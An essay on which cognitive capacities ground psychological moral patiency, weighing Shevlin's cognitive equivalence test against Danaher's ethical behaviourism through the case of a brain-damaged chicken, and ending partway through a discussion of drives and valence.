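# Which cognitive capacities matter for psychological moral patiency, and how to lower credence when one is missing

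## What psychological moral patiency is, and what a missing capacity could show

A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral concern for its own sake. Most people count humans, dogs and cats as moral patients, and hardly anyone counts a cup. Fish, insects, people in a vegetative state and perhaps some future machines are less clear cases, which philosophers mostly try to settle by asking what sort of mind the being has. In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Henry Shevlin (2021) introduced the term "psychological moral patiency" for the status a being has because of its mind. He was writing about artificial systems, but the idea applies equally to animals. He left largely open which mental capacities matter for this status and how much lacking one should count against a creature. A good test case is an imagined chicken that has lost a single capacity through brain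 damage but otherwise behaves as chickens do.

### Patients and agents

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, explains "for its own sake" in terms of interests. On his analysis, a being has moral status (the general term for being a moral patient) if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. A cat, for example, has an interest in not being hurt, and that interest is enough to make tormenting it wrong. A car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither has interests, because neither has a point of view from which things could go well or badly. People may have duties about how they treat the painting, but they don't owe those duties to it.

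Frances Kamm, quoted in the blog post *Moral patients* (2008), treats the painting slightly differently. She says a work of art or a tree can count "in its own right", because the mere fact that it would survive gives us a reason not to destroy it. But in her view we cannot act for its sake unless it has the capacity for sentience or consciousness.

Some reasons for treating an animal well also do not make it a moral patient. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might spread to their treatment of humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, such a reason gives the animal no moral status because it is based on someone else's good.

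A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Adult humans are usually both agents and patients, but neither status implies the other, as Shinozaki points out in *Consciousness-Free Approach to Animal Welfare*. Animals are the standard example of patients that are not agents. *Animal Morality* describes the philosopher Mark Rowlands's view that some animals may act from sympathy or indignation but lack the concepts and the capacity to reflect on their own thinking that responsibility requires. Lacking these does not count against their being patients. So if brain damage left a chicken even less able to weigh right and wrong, that would be no reason to care less about what happens to it.

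### Why "psychological"

Shevlin's definition of psychological moral patiency, which Shinozaki quotes, covers moral status that may arise from specific psychological capacities, such as sentience, autonomy and desires. The word "psychological" excludes other possible kinds of moral status. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, a reply to Shevlin, Danaher agrees that other kinds may exist and suggests that certain artifacts or natural wonders could have a status unconnected with any mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have also asked whether trees, species, ecosystems and mountains have moral status. Shinozaki finds it very plausible that people who lack all psychological capacities still have some moral status.

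A being that lacks psychological moral patiency could therefore still have moral status on other grounds. If a chicken turned out not to have the right sort of mind, someone could still hold that it matters as a living thing. Some philosophers reject these other grounds. DeGrazia thinks that plants have biological needs but no interests, because a thing that cannot feel cannot care whether it survives, and he also rejects the view that a being's relationships to others can give it moral status. Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, defend the claim that moral patients are mental patients. We can ask Shevlin's question without settling this dispute, because there is wide agreement that the mind is one source of moral status.

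### Consciousness, sentience and credence

A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. DeGrazia doubts that anyone can define the idea further without circularity. He suggests pointing to it instead, as what is present when we are awake or dreaming and absent in dreamless sleep or under a general anaesthetic.

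"Sentience" is a more ambiguous word. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, distinguishes three uses: for consciousness in general, for the experience of pleasure, pain and other states that feel good or bad, and for responsiveness to stimuli, which might involve no experience. DeGrazia's usage is the most helpful for thinking about animals. He defines sentience as the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which he takes to include satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring. In this sense, a creature could be conscious without being sentient if all its experiences were neutral.

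Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence is 0.9 that a healthy chicken is a moral patient thinks there is a 90% chance that it is one. Credence is easy to confuse with degree of moral status. Chalmers, like many others, distinguishes full moral status, which ordinary humans have, from partial moral status, which dogs have on a standard view. A credence of 0.5 that a chicken is a patient means that it is as likely as not to be one, not that it is half a patient. Brain damage could in principle make us less sure that the chicken matters, or make us think that it matters less. These two effects need separate treatment, and the question here is about the first.

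### Grounds and markers

Danaher separates three questions that he thinks people often confuse in arguments about moral status. The grounding question is what properties make a being a moral patient. The evidence question is how we could know that a being has those properties. The inference question is how we get from the evidence to the conclusion, and whether the evidence warrants it. He places his own work and Shevlin's mainly under the evidence question, with some interest in the inference question.

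A ground is a property that makes a being a moral patient, and philosophers disagree about which properties are grounds. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) note that a broadly Kantian view would pick out rational capacities and a broadly utilitarian one the capacity for pleasure and pain. Shinozaki contrasts the dominant view, which ties animals' moral status to phenomenal consciousness, with one that ties it to desire. On the latter view, a state is a desire because of how it functions, and it need not involve any feeling.

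One way to test a proposed ground for moral patiency is to imagine a being that lacks it but is otherwise as much like us as possible. Chalmers imagines "zombies", which are as close to ordinary humans as beings without consciousness can be. He judges, reasonably strongly, that one should save one conscious human from a runaway trolley rather than five zombies, which suggests that consciousness matters a great deal. He also imagines "Vulcans", which are conscious, think and pursue projects, but never feel good or bad. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and concludes that moral status does not require good or bad feelings. DeGrazia holds that it does, but he counts any form of caring as sentience, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Their remaining disagreement depends largely on whether a Vulcan that works all its life for the advance of science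 can be said to care about it.

The chicken resembles these cases in that it lacks one capacity but has the rest. Chalmers can stipulate that a zombie has no experience, but for a real animal we need evidence. A marker is a property that is evidence that a ground is present, but being evidence does not make anything a patient. Which properties are markers depends on what the grounds are. The philosopher Jilles Smids made this point against Danaher, who accepts that pain behaviour is good evidence of moral status only if one already thinks that sentience grounds moral status.

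A capacity can be a ground, a marker, both or neither, and its absence means something different in each case:

- Suppose that it is a ground. If it is the only one, a creature without it is not a psychological moral patient, however normal it looks, and our credence should fall about as far as we trust the theory and the diagnosis. If there are several grounds and each is sufficient alone, the loss closes one route to patiency and leaves the others open.
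- Suppose that it is only a marker. Then the creature may have lost a piece of evidence and kept the thing that it was evidence of. Speech is a very good sign that an adult human is sentient, yet when a stroke takes away someone's speech we do not start to wonder whether she can suffer.
- It may be both, if it is evidence for one ground and is also a separate ground. Someone might think that desires give a creature moral status by themselves, and also that creatures with desires usually have feelings. For that person the loss of desire removes one ground and weakens the case for the other.
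- If it is neither, the loss should leave our credence where it was. The ability to find north is probably like this.

A capacity's presence can be much stronger or weaker evidence than its absence. Speech is strong evidence when present but weak evidence when missing, since so many creatures that can suffer have never spoken. For a precondition, absence is the stronger evidence. For DeGrazia, consciousness is not enough for moral status, because a conscious being might find nothing pleasant or unpleasant, but sentience requires consciousness, so learning that a creature lacks it would settle the matter. How the capacity came to be missing also matters. If a whole species has never shown some marker, one possible explanation is that the species never had the ground either. If one chicken loses the marker after an injury, the injury already explains the loss, and the remaining question is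 whether it damaged the ground too.

How much a missing capacity matters also depends on the form of the inference. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, distinguishes an argument from analogy from an inference to the best explanation. In an argument from analogy, we reason that an animal is like accepted patients in the important respects and so is probably a patient. Each missing capacity is then another difference, and we have to decide whether it is important. In an inference to the best explanation, we reason that the animal does things, such as guarding a wound, that are hard to explain unless it feels pain. A missing capacity then counts against patiency only if it makes that explanation worse. This seems the better way to think about an injured chicken, because we have to say what the lost capacity had to do with the pain.

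### Five criteria that Shevlin finds wanting

Shevlin surveys five criteria someone might use to judge whether an artificial system is a psychological moral patient. Each would also work for animals.

Intuitive judgment is the simplest way to identify moral patients, but things that may have no mind at all can trigger it. Shevlin cites research on people's emotional reactions to a robot, including a study that used electroencephalography (recording the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) to measure empathy for a robot hand in apparent pain. Intuition can also miss beings that do have moral status. People have at various times denied that status to foreigners, women and the disabled, presumably without sensing any mistake.

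Intelligence does not seem to be what we respond to when we decide to protect an animal. Shevlin gives the example of octopuses. The United Kingdom extended its law on animal experiments to them in 1993 because their complex nervous systems made it reasonable to infer that they might feel pain, not because of their intelligence as such. There is similar evidence from machines. Shevlin's later paper, *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, cites a large 2023 study in which people talking to a language model recognised it as a machine in only 60 per cent of trials. He adds that most experts would still have denied that such models were particularly strong candidates for consciousness.

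Desires and autonomous behaviour look more promising, but the criterion includes too much if one reads "desire" loosely. Shevlin thinks the philosopher Erica Neely would accept very broad notions of both, and she grants that her proposal involves "a large expansion to the moral community". Shevlin replies, using John Basl's example about maple trees, that obligations based on such a broad notion would have little practical relevance. Shinozaki reports a similar objection from Jonathan Birch about the single-celled paramecium, which has no nervous system but does have states that drive it to escape from harm. Shinozaki answers, following François Kammerer, that desires come in many degrees of sophistication and one can set the threshold above the paramecium. This is reasonable, but one must then justify where to set the threshold.

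Most people would use evidence of sentience as the criterion, but experts disagree about what the evidence shows. Shevlin's notes point to disputes over whether fish feel pain and what we might learn from insects about the origins of consciousness. His later paper explains that theories of consciousness have not resolved such disputes because researchers often propose new theories but rarely refute old ones, and because most theories can be read loosely or strictly. Global workspace theory, for instance, identifies conscious processing with the sharing of information across a whole system. On a loose reading, quite simple systems might be conscious, but far fewer would qualify on a stricter reading that mentions working memory or the ability to report. *Ethics without sentience* describes Kammerer's complaint that people replace the hard question of who has moral status with the question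 of who is sentient, and end up disagreeing just as much. This is mainly an objection to using sentience as a test, since sentience could be hard to detect and still be what makes a chicken matter.

Danaher proposes behavioural equivalence, on which a being that behaves roughly like an accepted moral patient gives us sufficient evidence that it is one too. Shevlin considers this the best of the five proposals, but he worries that an engineer could build a system to pass whatever behavioural criteria we fix, and that the approach gives no guidance about a being whose behaviour is unlike that of any known patient. He also worries that similar behaviour sometimes comes from very different mechanisms, as when animals go on responding after surgeons have removed much of the brain.

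### Cognitive equivalence

Shevlin proposes the cognitive equivalence strategy, a variant of Danaher's proposal. On this strategy, a system should count as a psychological moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as nonhuman animals, that we already regard as psychological moral patients. Behaviour remains relevant as evidence of those mechanisms.

"To the extent that" could mean that a being with more of the shared mechanisms has more moral status, or that we should be more confident that it has moral status. The second reading fits better with a paper about how we could know, and it makes the proposal a claim about credence.

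As illustrations of the mechanisms he has in mind, Shevlin mentions:

- episodic memory, which is memory for particular past events, and "mental time travel", the ability to relive the past or imagine the future;
- working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time while one uses it;
- metacognitive representation, or keeping track of one's own mental states;
- theory of mind, or working out what others think and want;
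- creative problem-solving;
- affective states, such as emotions and moods;
- an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable.

Danaher, who collects these examples from Shevlin's paper, stresses that neither he nor Shevlin specifies an exact set of capacities. They understandably want an approach that works whichever psychological theory of moral status is right, but without such a set we cannot yet apply the proposal to the chicken. A chicken shares many mechanisms with other accepted patients, including those that keep it upright, and nobody thinks that all of them bear on its moral status. Among the examples, affective states are a plausible ground of moral status, while working memory and creative problem-solving look like markers of it at most. None of the more elaborate capacities can be a requirement, because a newborn baby is a moral patient if anything is, and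 it does not yet imagine its future or work out what other people believe.

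## The brain-damaged chicken, and whether normal behaviour settles its status

Suppose your credence that a healthy adult chicken is a moral patient is 0.9. The chicken then suffers a brain injury. A vet finds that it has lost one capacity, such as the ability to learn, but otherwise behaves as it did before. It eats, preens, runs away from dogs and limps when it hurts a leg. What should your credence be now?

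The thought experiment keeps fixed the chicken's species, its body, its life up to the injury and all of its behaviour except what depends on the lost capacity. We also assume that the capacity is certainly gone, although a real diagnosis could be wrong. We then vary the loss. The chicken might lose its drives, its ability to tell other birds apart, or several capacities together. If losing the ability to recognise other birds hardly changes your credence that the chicken is a moral patient, and losing its drives changes it a lot, you think drives matter more. Comparing species is less helpful because a chicken differs from a bee in so many ways that it is hard to say which of them makes us less confident about the bee.

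McMahan (2021) describes a similar case of "unconnected individuals" who can feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, and so live entirely in the present. Because he stipulates that they are sentient, anyone who thinks sentience is enough for moral status will count them as patients. With the chicken, we stipulate the behaviour and leave open whether it feels anything. McMahan's individuals would probably also behave very oddly, since an animal that wanted nothing would have no reason to look for food.

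### Normal on which tests?

Even if the injured chicken "otherwise behaves normally", some test could tell it from a healthy one. If someone puts food under a red cup every day for a fortnight, a healthy chicken will start going straight to the red cup, and a chicken that cannot learn will not. A chicken that cannot tell other birds apart might seem normal alone in a pen, but in a flock it might keep fighting birds that had beaten it the day before. If a chicken passed every test of learning that anyone could think of, it would be sensible to conclude that it could learn and that the vet had made a mistake.

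Phenomenal consciousness might be an exception. If Chalmers's zombies are possible, a chicken could in principle lose all experience and go on behaving exactly as before, but no vet could detect the loss. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues that we should treat a zombie like any other human being, because we can only have duties we are able to follow and we have only outward signs to go on. When a reviewer asked what we should do about a confirmed zombie, he answered that there could not be one, because no confirmation would outweigh the behaviour.

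That answer does not carry over to capacities that consist largely in being able to do something. If a chicken cannot learn, for example, we can confirm this by giving it things to learn. So the thought experiment is coherent for most of the capacities philosophers have proposed, as long as we say which tests the chicken passes and which it fails. Researchers on animal cognition already have many suitable tests. *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* mentions the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that set artificial systems some of the standard ones. The best reading of "otherwise normal" is that the chicken does as well as healthy chickens on a broad range of tests, apart from those that require the missing capacity. The tests should cover how it behaves in its pen, reacts to injury, chooses between foods and gets on with other birds.

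Even on this reading, losing a capacity will tend to affect several behaviours, because animals use the same capacity in many activities. A chicken that cannot learn, for example, will stop looking normal once its owner moves the feeder. The description fits best over a short period in familiar surroundings.

The injured chicken may also do the same things as before for different reasons. A healthy chicken might go to the feeder because it expects food there, while the injured one goes out of habit, and the two would look the same to an observer. If behaviour is evidence of a mind because of what normally causes it, we need to know whether the injured chicken's behaviour still has that cause.

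### Animals without a cerebrum

Surgeons have removed far more of some animals' brains than is missing in the thought experiment. A decerebrate animal has lost its cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, or the connection between its cerebrum and brainstem. Shevlin's paper cites a 1997 study by Michael Gentle, who induced arthritis in chickens with sodium urate, the salt whose crystals cause gout in humans. Gentle reported that decerebrate chickens still showed pain-related behaviour, which might include limping or keeping weight off the sore leg.

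This result means that a chicken does not need its cerebrum for at least some of the behaviour we normally take as a sign of pain. It does not settle whether the decerebrate chickens were in pain. Either they were, and a chicken can feel pain without a cerebrum, or they were not, and the lower parts of the nervous system can produce this behaviour without any feeling. It is therefore hard to maintain both that pain requires the cerebrum and that these behaviours are enough by themselves to show that a chicken is in pain.

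A decerebrate chicken does not fit the thought experiment, however, because its behaviour is not otherwise normal. In nineteenth-century experiments, pigeons without their cerebral hemispheres kept their balance and flew when thrown into the air, but they did not look for food. The famous headless chicken of the 1940s, which had kept most of its brainstem, could walk clumsily and lunge at the ground. Babies born without most of the cerebrum can sometimes breathe, feed and cry. The behaviours that survive are mostly reflexes and basic patterns of movement, while activity that the animal starts for itself tends to disappear.

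Rats without a cortex come closer to the thought experiment. The cortex is the outer layer of the cerebrum, so these rats keep the deeper parts that a decerebrate animal loses. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play with one another as juveniles. But in 1984 Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb found that rats without a cortex could learn to swim to a visible platform but not to find a hidden one from its location. If the experimenters had used only the visible platform, they might have concluded that these rats learned normally. These findings may not apply to chickens, because a bird's cerebrum is laid out differently and lacks the layered cortex of a mammal.

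These experiments suggest that we should give some normal behaviours more weight than others. If a chicken can still limp after losing its whole cerebrum, our injured chicken's limp is very weak evidence about what else it has kept. Looking for food without prompting, or learning to avoid the place where something hurt it, is stronger evidence because an animal needs more of its brain to do these things. An otherwise normal chicken does many such things, so it has a much stronger claim to be a patient than a decerebrate one.

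### Danaher's case for relying on behaviour

Danaher calls the view behind the behavioural equivalence test "ethical behaviourism". He was thinking of robots, but his argument is general. Theories of moral status base it on properties such as consciousness or having interests, which we cannot observe directly in anyone else. Danaher concludes that, for practical purposes, behaviour is our only insight into whether these properties are present.

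Danaher requires only rough equivalence, so the test is fairly easy to pass. Exact equivalence would be too strict, because any two people differ in their looks, habits and beliefs. In Danaher's view, a being need only display most of the relevant behaviour in similar circumstances. A chicken that had lost a single capacity would normally pass.

Danaher's test can establish moral status but cannot rule it out, because he does not claim that similar behaviour is necessary for it. If an injury paralysed the chicken so that it did nothing, his test would leave its status open.

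Some people, including the philosopher Sven Nyholm, object to ethical behaviourism because they think what matters is what goes on inside. Danaher replies that this confuses what grounds moral status with what counts as evidence of it, which is a convincing but limited answer. He and Shevlin could agree fully about why a healthy chicken matters and still disagree about how much to infer from an injured one's behaviour.

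Danaher also offers a "comparative principle", which *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* quotes in full. If one being behaves like another in the ways that we think justify our duties to the other, then either we have the same duties to both, or we have to reconsider whether that behaviour justified the duties. Gentle's chickens show why the second option is important. If we are convinced that a decerebrate chicken feels nothing, we can't keep saying that limping alone justifies our concern for healthy chickens. We would have to find something else that healthy chickens do and check whether the decerebrate one does it too.

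In the same paper, Smids objects that ethical behaviourism does not match how people actually judge. He cites research by Sherry Turkle and others on people who interact with Aibo, a robot dog, and Paro, a robot seal. These people respond to the robots as if they had feelings, but when asked directly, most draw on what they know about how the robots work and say that they have none. This is a problem for Danaher's claim that inference from behaviour is an essential part of everyday ethics. Smids acknowledges that it is less of a problem for Danaher's claim that we ought to go by behaviour, because people could be wrong to do anything else.

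Smids makes a more damaging criticism. He points out that Danaher's original view transfers our full confidence about the accepted patient to the new case, although an argument from analogy gives its conclusion only some degree of support. Danaher is more cautious in his reply to Shevlin, where he says that a being that acts like a patient "probably" is one, and that our verdict may have to be tentative when we can make few comparisons. This version is better, but it means that a credence of 0.9 for a healthy chicken does not automatically justify 0.9 for the injured chicken, even if they behave similarly. You also have to consider whether the injury gives you a reason to interpret the behaviour differently.

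Danaher also argues that we could not identify and protect moral patients in practice without relying on behaviour. This is a good reason to have a workable rule, but it does not make behaviour stronger evidence of patiency. Smids notes that mistakes in either direction can do harm. If we wrongly deny that a being is a patient, we may abuse it, and if we wrongly accept that it is one, we may spend time and money on it that others needed. So we should estimate how likely the chicken is to be a patient before deciding how cautious to be.

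### Creatures unlike any we know

Shevlin objects that behavioural equivalence gives no guidance about unfamiliar beings. For example, the test would leave us agnostic about an alien that moved like no animal on Earth, even if it had a rich mental life.

Danaher replies that agnosticism is a fault only if we have good evidence of another kind that the alien is a patient, and he and Shevlin disagree about whether we do. This seems right as a defence of a sufficient condition, because a test that sometimes gives no result can still be correct when it does give one.

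An example from Smids makes the problem look smaller still. He imagines a robot animal that has the same processing capacities as a robot dog but finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit, wags its tail like a dog and spins like a cat. It is not roughly equivalent to any one animal, but if the robot dog is a patient, so is this robot, because it has whatever property makes the robot dog a patient. This is one of Smids's reasons for preferring inference to the best explanation over analogy. Another is that we already credit hamsters and lions with sentience although they behave very differently from us. A behaviourist who uses inference to the best explanation can therefore draw some conclusions about unfamiliar creatures.

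In some real cases, behaviour in the ordinary sense reveals too little. Shevlin's notes include a 2006 study in which Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her house, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers, although she gave no outward sign of awareness. Danaher can accept this result, because he counts the brain's observable activity as a kind of behaviour. He can add that the researchers understood the scans only because healthy volunteers could follow the same instructions and say so. But the example shows that we can sometimes learn more about an individual from her brain than from anything she does with her body.

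None of this does much to lower our credence that the injured chicken is a moral patient. It behaves very much like other chickens, so we can easily compare it with them.

### Faked behaviour

Danaher calls Shevlin's worry about crafty engineers the gaming problem. He gives the example of a machine that can do little besides approach and avoid things, which we might take as evidence of robust preferences. Shevlin thinks it is a problem for any theory that defines a morally relevant capacity by a specific behaviour or way of processing information. He quotes Brian Tomasik's warning that with any simple metric people can "game the system by constructing degenerate examples".

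Danaher accepts that people can game behavioural tests but says the same is true of every test for a mental capacity. In lie detection, for example, investigators worried that liars could prepare for their questions, so they began measuring the body and later the brain. But people can beat a traditional lie detector by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and tests that use brain recordings by directing their attention in certain ways. Danaher recommends using many varied criteria and updating them as people learn to cheat.

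Every test can be gamed, but some are harder to game than others. Making a machine whimper when someone hits it is much easier than giving it the whole internal organisation that leads an animal to whimper. A test that checked for both would be harder to game than one that checked only for whimpering. So Shevlin is right that evidence about mechanisms helps, even though his own test can also be gamed.

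How likely gaming is also depends on where the behaviour came from. Smids argues that we should consider a robot's design process and its designer's intentions, and this is easy to defend. If we know a company built a robot's sad face to win customers' sympathy, the face is poor evidence of sadness. We can set the gaming problem aside for the injured chicken. Nobody designed it to impress us, and it grew up with the same kind of brain as other chickens. We also have no reason to think a random brain injury would produce a convincing imitation of an animal with feelings, even though natural selection sometimes favours deceptive displays, as when a plover drags a healthy wing to draw a fox away from its nest.

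With language models the problem is harder to avoid. Developers train them to predict text that people wrote, so a model may describe loneliness fluently whether or not anything inside it resembles loneliness. In *My research*, Shevlin says his essay *Behaviourism's Revenge* is about why the public's willingness to attribute consciousness to AI will probably outpace the science. He doubts that the science can settle such questions, and expects that if people settle them at all, it will probably be because close relationships with AI systems have changed public attitudes. That change would not be evidence that the systems are conscious. But a difference in mechanism does not prove that language models lack minds, and Shevlin co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2020s critique of arguments that try to debunk the idea that they have them. Whether or not language models have minds, the chicken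 differs from them because it did not acquire its behaviour by learning to reproduce ours.

### Pain behaviour without a brain

Shevlin's hardest case for Danaher is a hypothetical deep-sea slug that shows pain behaviour like that of a more complex animal. "Peripheral mechanisms" in its skin produce this behaviour without involving a central nervous system. Most people would hesitate to say that the slug is in pain. Shevlin thinks they would be right to hesitate, and that the slug's lack of a more sophisticated cognitive architecture (the overall organisation of its mental processes) defeats its claim to moral status.

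Danaher grants that people would hesitate but asks whether they have good reason to. If we say the slug lacks moral status because it lacks the right architecture, we seem to have assumed that behaviour is not enough, which is the point in dispute. We could just as easily start from the behaviour and conclude that the slug has moral status, and he thinks we should.

He is right that intuition about the slug proves little by itself. But we have an independent reason to be suspicious of behaviour that comes from simple local mechanisms, because some humans can tell us what they feel when it happens. When someone pinches the foot of a person with a completely severed spinal cord, the leg may pull away although she feels nothing. Circuits in the lower spinal cord are enough to produce the movement. It is therefore reasonable to put less weight on withdrawal in an animal when we know that a similarly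 local circuit produces it. This argument relies on evidence that this particular behaviour can occur without pain, so it leaves open whether other behaviour could be enough.

Danaher could fairly respond that the person's other behaviour, including what she says, shows that she feels nothing in her foot. This suggests that the slug example depends on how much the slug does. If it only pulls away from sharp objects, it is not behaving much like a chicken or a dog, and it probably would not pass Danaher's test. But suppose it also protects an injury for days, learns which places are dangerous and puts up with more damage when it is hungry. Then its skin must be combining information from different sources and storing it for later, which is a large part of what brains do. It would be odd to dismiss such a slug just because this processing happens in an unusual part of its body.

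So Shevlin is still right that a behaviour becomes weaker evidence of feeling when we learn that the mechanism behind it can work without feeling. His stronger suggestion, that a creature without a sophisticated central architecture has no claim to moral patiency, is persuasive only if we imagine a creature that does very little.

The same reasoning applies to our chicken's limp. If the brain injury spared everything that used to make the chicken limp when it was hurt, the limp is as good a sign of pain as it was before. But we should discount the limp if the injury destroyed whatever used to register bodily damage as bad, and a reflex now produces the limp on its own.

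### People with unusual brains

Danaher's best-known counterexample to Shevlin is people born with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain. According to Danaher, their brains lack certain structures that most humans have. The condition can be severe, but some of these people behave fairly normally. He asks whether he should disregard their moral status because they lack some cortical structures that he thinks of as normal. He obviously should not, so he sees no reason to treat the slug differently.

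We can all agree that the people with hydrocephalus are moral patients. It is less clear that the example counts against Shevlin, because it concerns missing brain structures and his test concerns missing cognitive mechanisms. A person with hydrocephalus who holds down a job, remembers her childhood and plans her holidays has memory and the ability to plan, though her brain evidently has an unusual layout. By Shevlin's test, she shares the relevant mechanisms with other people and is as clear a case of a moral patient as anyone. The example would count against him only if she behaved normally without those mechanisms, and nothing in Danaher's description suggests that.

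The two cases also differ in when the brain became abnormal. Congenital hydrocephalus begins before birth, so the person's brain can organise itself around the fluid throughout development, whereas an adult chicken's brain has already developed when it is injured. If scans showed the same amount of missing tissue in both, we should be more confident that the person had kept the functions this tissue usually performs than that the chicken had.

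The example does support the more modest conclusion that good performance on a direct test of a capacity outweighs missing brain tissue, which is only indirect evidence that the capacity is missing. Suppose the vet's only evidence is a scan showing that the chicken lacks the tissue other chickens use for learning. If it still learns as well as the rest of the flock, we should trust its performance and conclude that another part of its brain supports learning. The thought experiment stipulates that the capacity itself is gone, but with a real animal we would have to rule out this kind of compensation before lowering our credence.

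### Whether brain evidence is really separate

A more general argument of Danaher's underlies these examples. He denies that evidence about cognition is separate from evidence about behaviour, and says it is "behaviour all the way down". Nobody could work out what a brain region does just by looking at scans or slices of tissue. Researchers found out by observing that people with damage in one place could not form long-term memories, while people with damage in another became impulsive or had trouble with language. Even now, psychologists test working memory by giving people tasks.

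We did learn what brain regions do from behavioural evidence, but information about a particular animal's brain can still add to what we know from its behaviour. People first calibrated thermometers partly against their own sense of hot and cold, yet we now use thermometers to correct that sense, for instance when someone with a fever feels cold. Similarly, what we have learned about brains, mostly from the behaviour of other humans and animals, can change how we interpret what one chicken does.

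Danaher's broad definition of behaviour makes his position harder to assess here. If brain activity counts as behaviour, a chicken with an abnormal brain does not behave quite normally, and a behaviourist can take the abnormality into account. Shevlin similarly says in his notes that Danaher might accept the importance of theoretical explanations and only want to restate them in terms of what a creature would be expected to do. Philosophers can make such restatements with a Ramsey sentence, which replaces "the chicken is hungry" with, roughly, "the chicken is in some state that going without food causes and that makes it search and eat". Since this can in principle be done for most of the vocabulary of cognitive science, Shevlin suggests that he and Danaher would then disagree little, and that "ethical behaviourism" would be a misleading name for Danaher's view.

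The remaining disagreement is about reliability. Danaher holds that evidence from outside behaviour, narrowly understood, is never reliable enough to defeat behavioural evidence. The example of spinal reflexes suggests that this claim is too strong, but there is no agreed ranking of the kinds of evidence to replace it. Coefficient Giving's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017) contrasts this field with research on treatments for poor sleep, where randomised controlled trials are clearly the most informative studies. It finds extreme disagreement among experts about which types of evidence are most informative about which creatures are conscious. We therefore can't settle the matter by deferring to neuroscientists or animal behaviour researchers, and have to ask in each case why a piece of evidence should be a sign of feeling.

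Danaher ends with a puzzle about how this reasoning could have started. We seem to need behaviour to find out about minds, but we also need assumptions about minds to make sense of behaviour. He suspects that people began with their own experience and the behaviour that goes with it, and he thinks this is a problem because we cannot use our own experience as evidence about the moral status of others. Smids offers a way out. Knowing that I flinch and cry out when I am in pain does not prove that a dog is in pain when it does something similar, but it gives me a hypothesis, which I can compare with other explanations using the dog's behaviour as evidence.

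### The two tests applied to the chicken

The two tests give similar answers for a chicken missing one capacity. The chicken is a patient on Danaher's test because it still does most of what healthy chickens do. Shevlin's test supports almost as high a credence that it is a patient as before the injury, because it still has nearly all of its cognitive mechanisms. Danaher thinks he and Shevlin may not disagree much in practice.

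Suppose the chicken loses one capacity after another, but each time habits or reflexes compensate enough for it to keep looking roughly normal in its pen. Danaher's test gives the same result as at the start, as long as the resemblance is close enough. On Shevlin's test, our credence should fall with each loss. Shevlin's answer seems better here, because by the end we would know that very different processes were producing the behaviour that originally convinced us.

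But Shevlin's test still needs the list of relevant capacities that he left open. Suppose that one chicken has lost the ability to recognise other birds and another has lost whatever makes injuries feel bad to it. Each has lost one mechanism, but the second loss should lower our credence more. The first chicken probably still limps because its leg hurts, while the second may limp for some other reason.

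## Registering good and bad, and having drives

When a chicken treads on a drawing pin, nerve endings in its foot respond to the damage, it has a drive to rest the foot, its brain registers the event as bad, and it presumably feels pain. These usually happen together, so people tend to talk about them as one. But drugs, injuries and illness can separate them, and they differ greatly in how relevant they are to moral patiency.

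### Four things that usually go together

Nociception is the detection of actual or possible damage to the body. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, describes nociceptors as nerve endings that respond to harmful heat, pressure or chemicals and make the animal pull back. He takes pain to be an unpleasant experience, so nociception alone is not enough for pain, although pain ordinarily requires nociception or something like it. For example, when a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthetic, the knife sets off her nociceptors and her heart rate may rise, but she feels nothing and has no urge to protect the wound.

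A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes behaviour towards meeting a need. It can occur without anything registering as good or bad. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, so it has something like a drive to recharge. But the low charge only triggers that one response, and the machine does not learn to avoid the room where its battery ran down.

Valence registration is a process inside a creature that represents events as good or bad for it. The best sign of it is that an event affects many kinds of behaviour. An animal that registers a shock as bad will avoid the place where it happened and give up some food to escape it, but put up with the shock if the food is important enough.

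Lastly, the creature may feel the event as good or bad. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews evidence that people can register valence without feeling it. In one experiment, researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at volunteers too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers' ratings of their own mood did not change, but the faces affected how thirsty volunteers responded to a fruit drink. Compared with those shown neutral faces, those shown happy faces poured more, drank more and would pay more for it, while those shown angry faces poured less, drank less and would pay less. Berridge argues that the faces cannot simply have made people more alert, because happy and angry faces had opposite effects.

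These four things do not always occur in sequence. An amputee can feel pain in a foot that no longer exists, and a chicken can be hungry without any damage to its body.

### How a drive works

The simplest kind of drive is a control loop. It has a set point *s*, which is the value some quantity is supposed to have, and a sensor that measures the actual value *x*. The loop acts to reduce the error, *s* − *x*. In many loops a larger error produces a stronger correction, so the correction weakens as *x* gets closer to *s*.

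A chicken keeps its body temperature near a set point of about 41°C. A cold chicken shivers, fluffs up its feathers and moves closer to other birds, and a hot one pants and looks for shade. Set points can change. Junglefowl, the wild relatives of chickens, eat very little while they sit on their eggs, even with food beside the nest. In 1980 David Sherry and colleagues found evidence that the hens' set point for body weight falls during this period. Hens that had gone without food ate more when they got it back, but only until they reached the lower weight normal for that stage of sitting.

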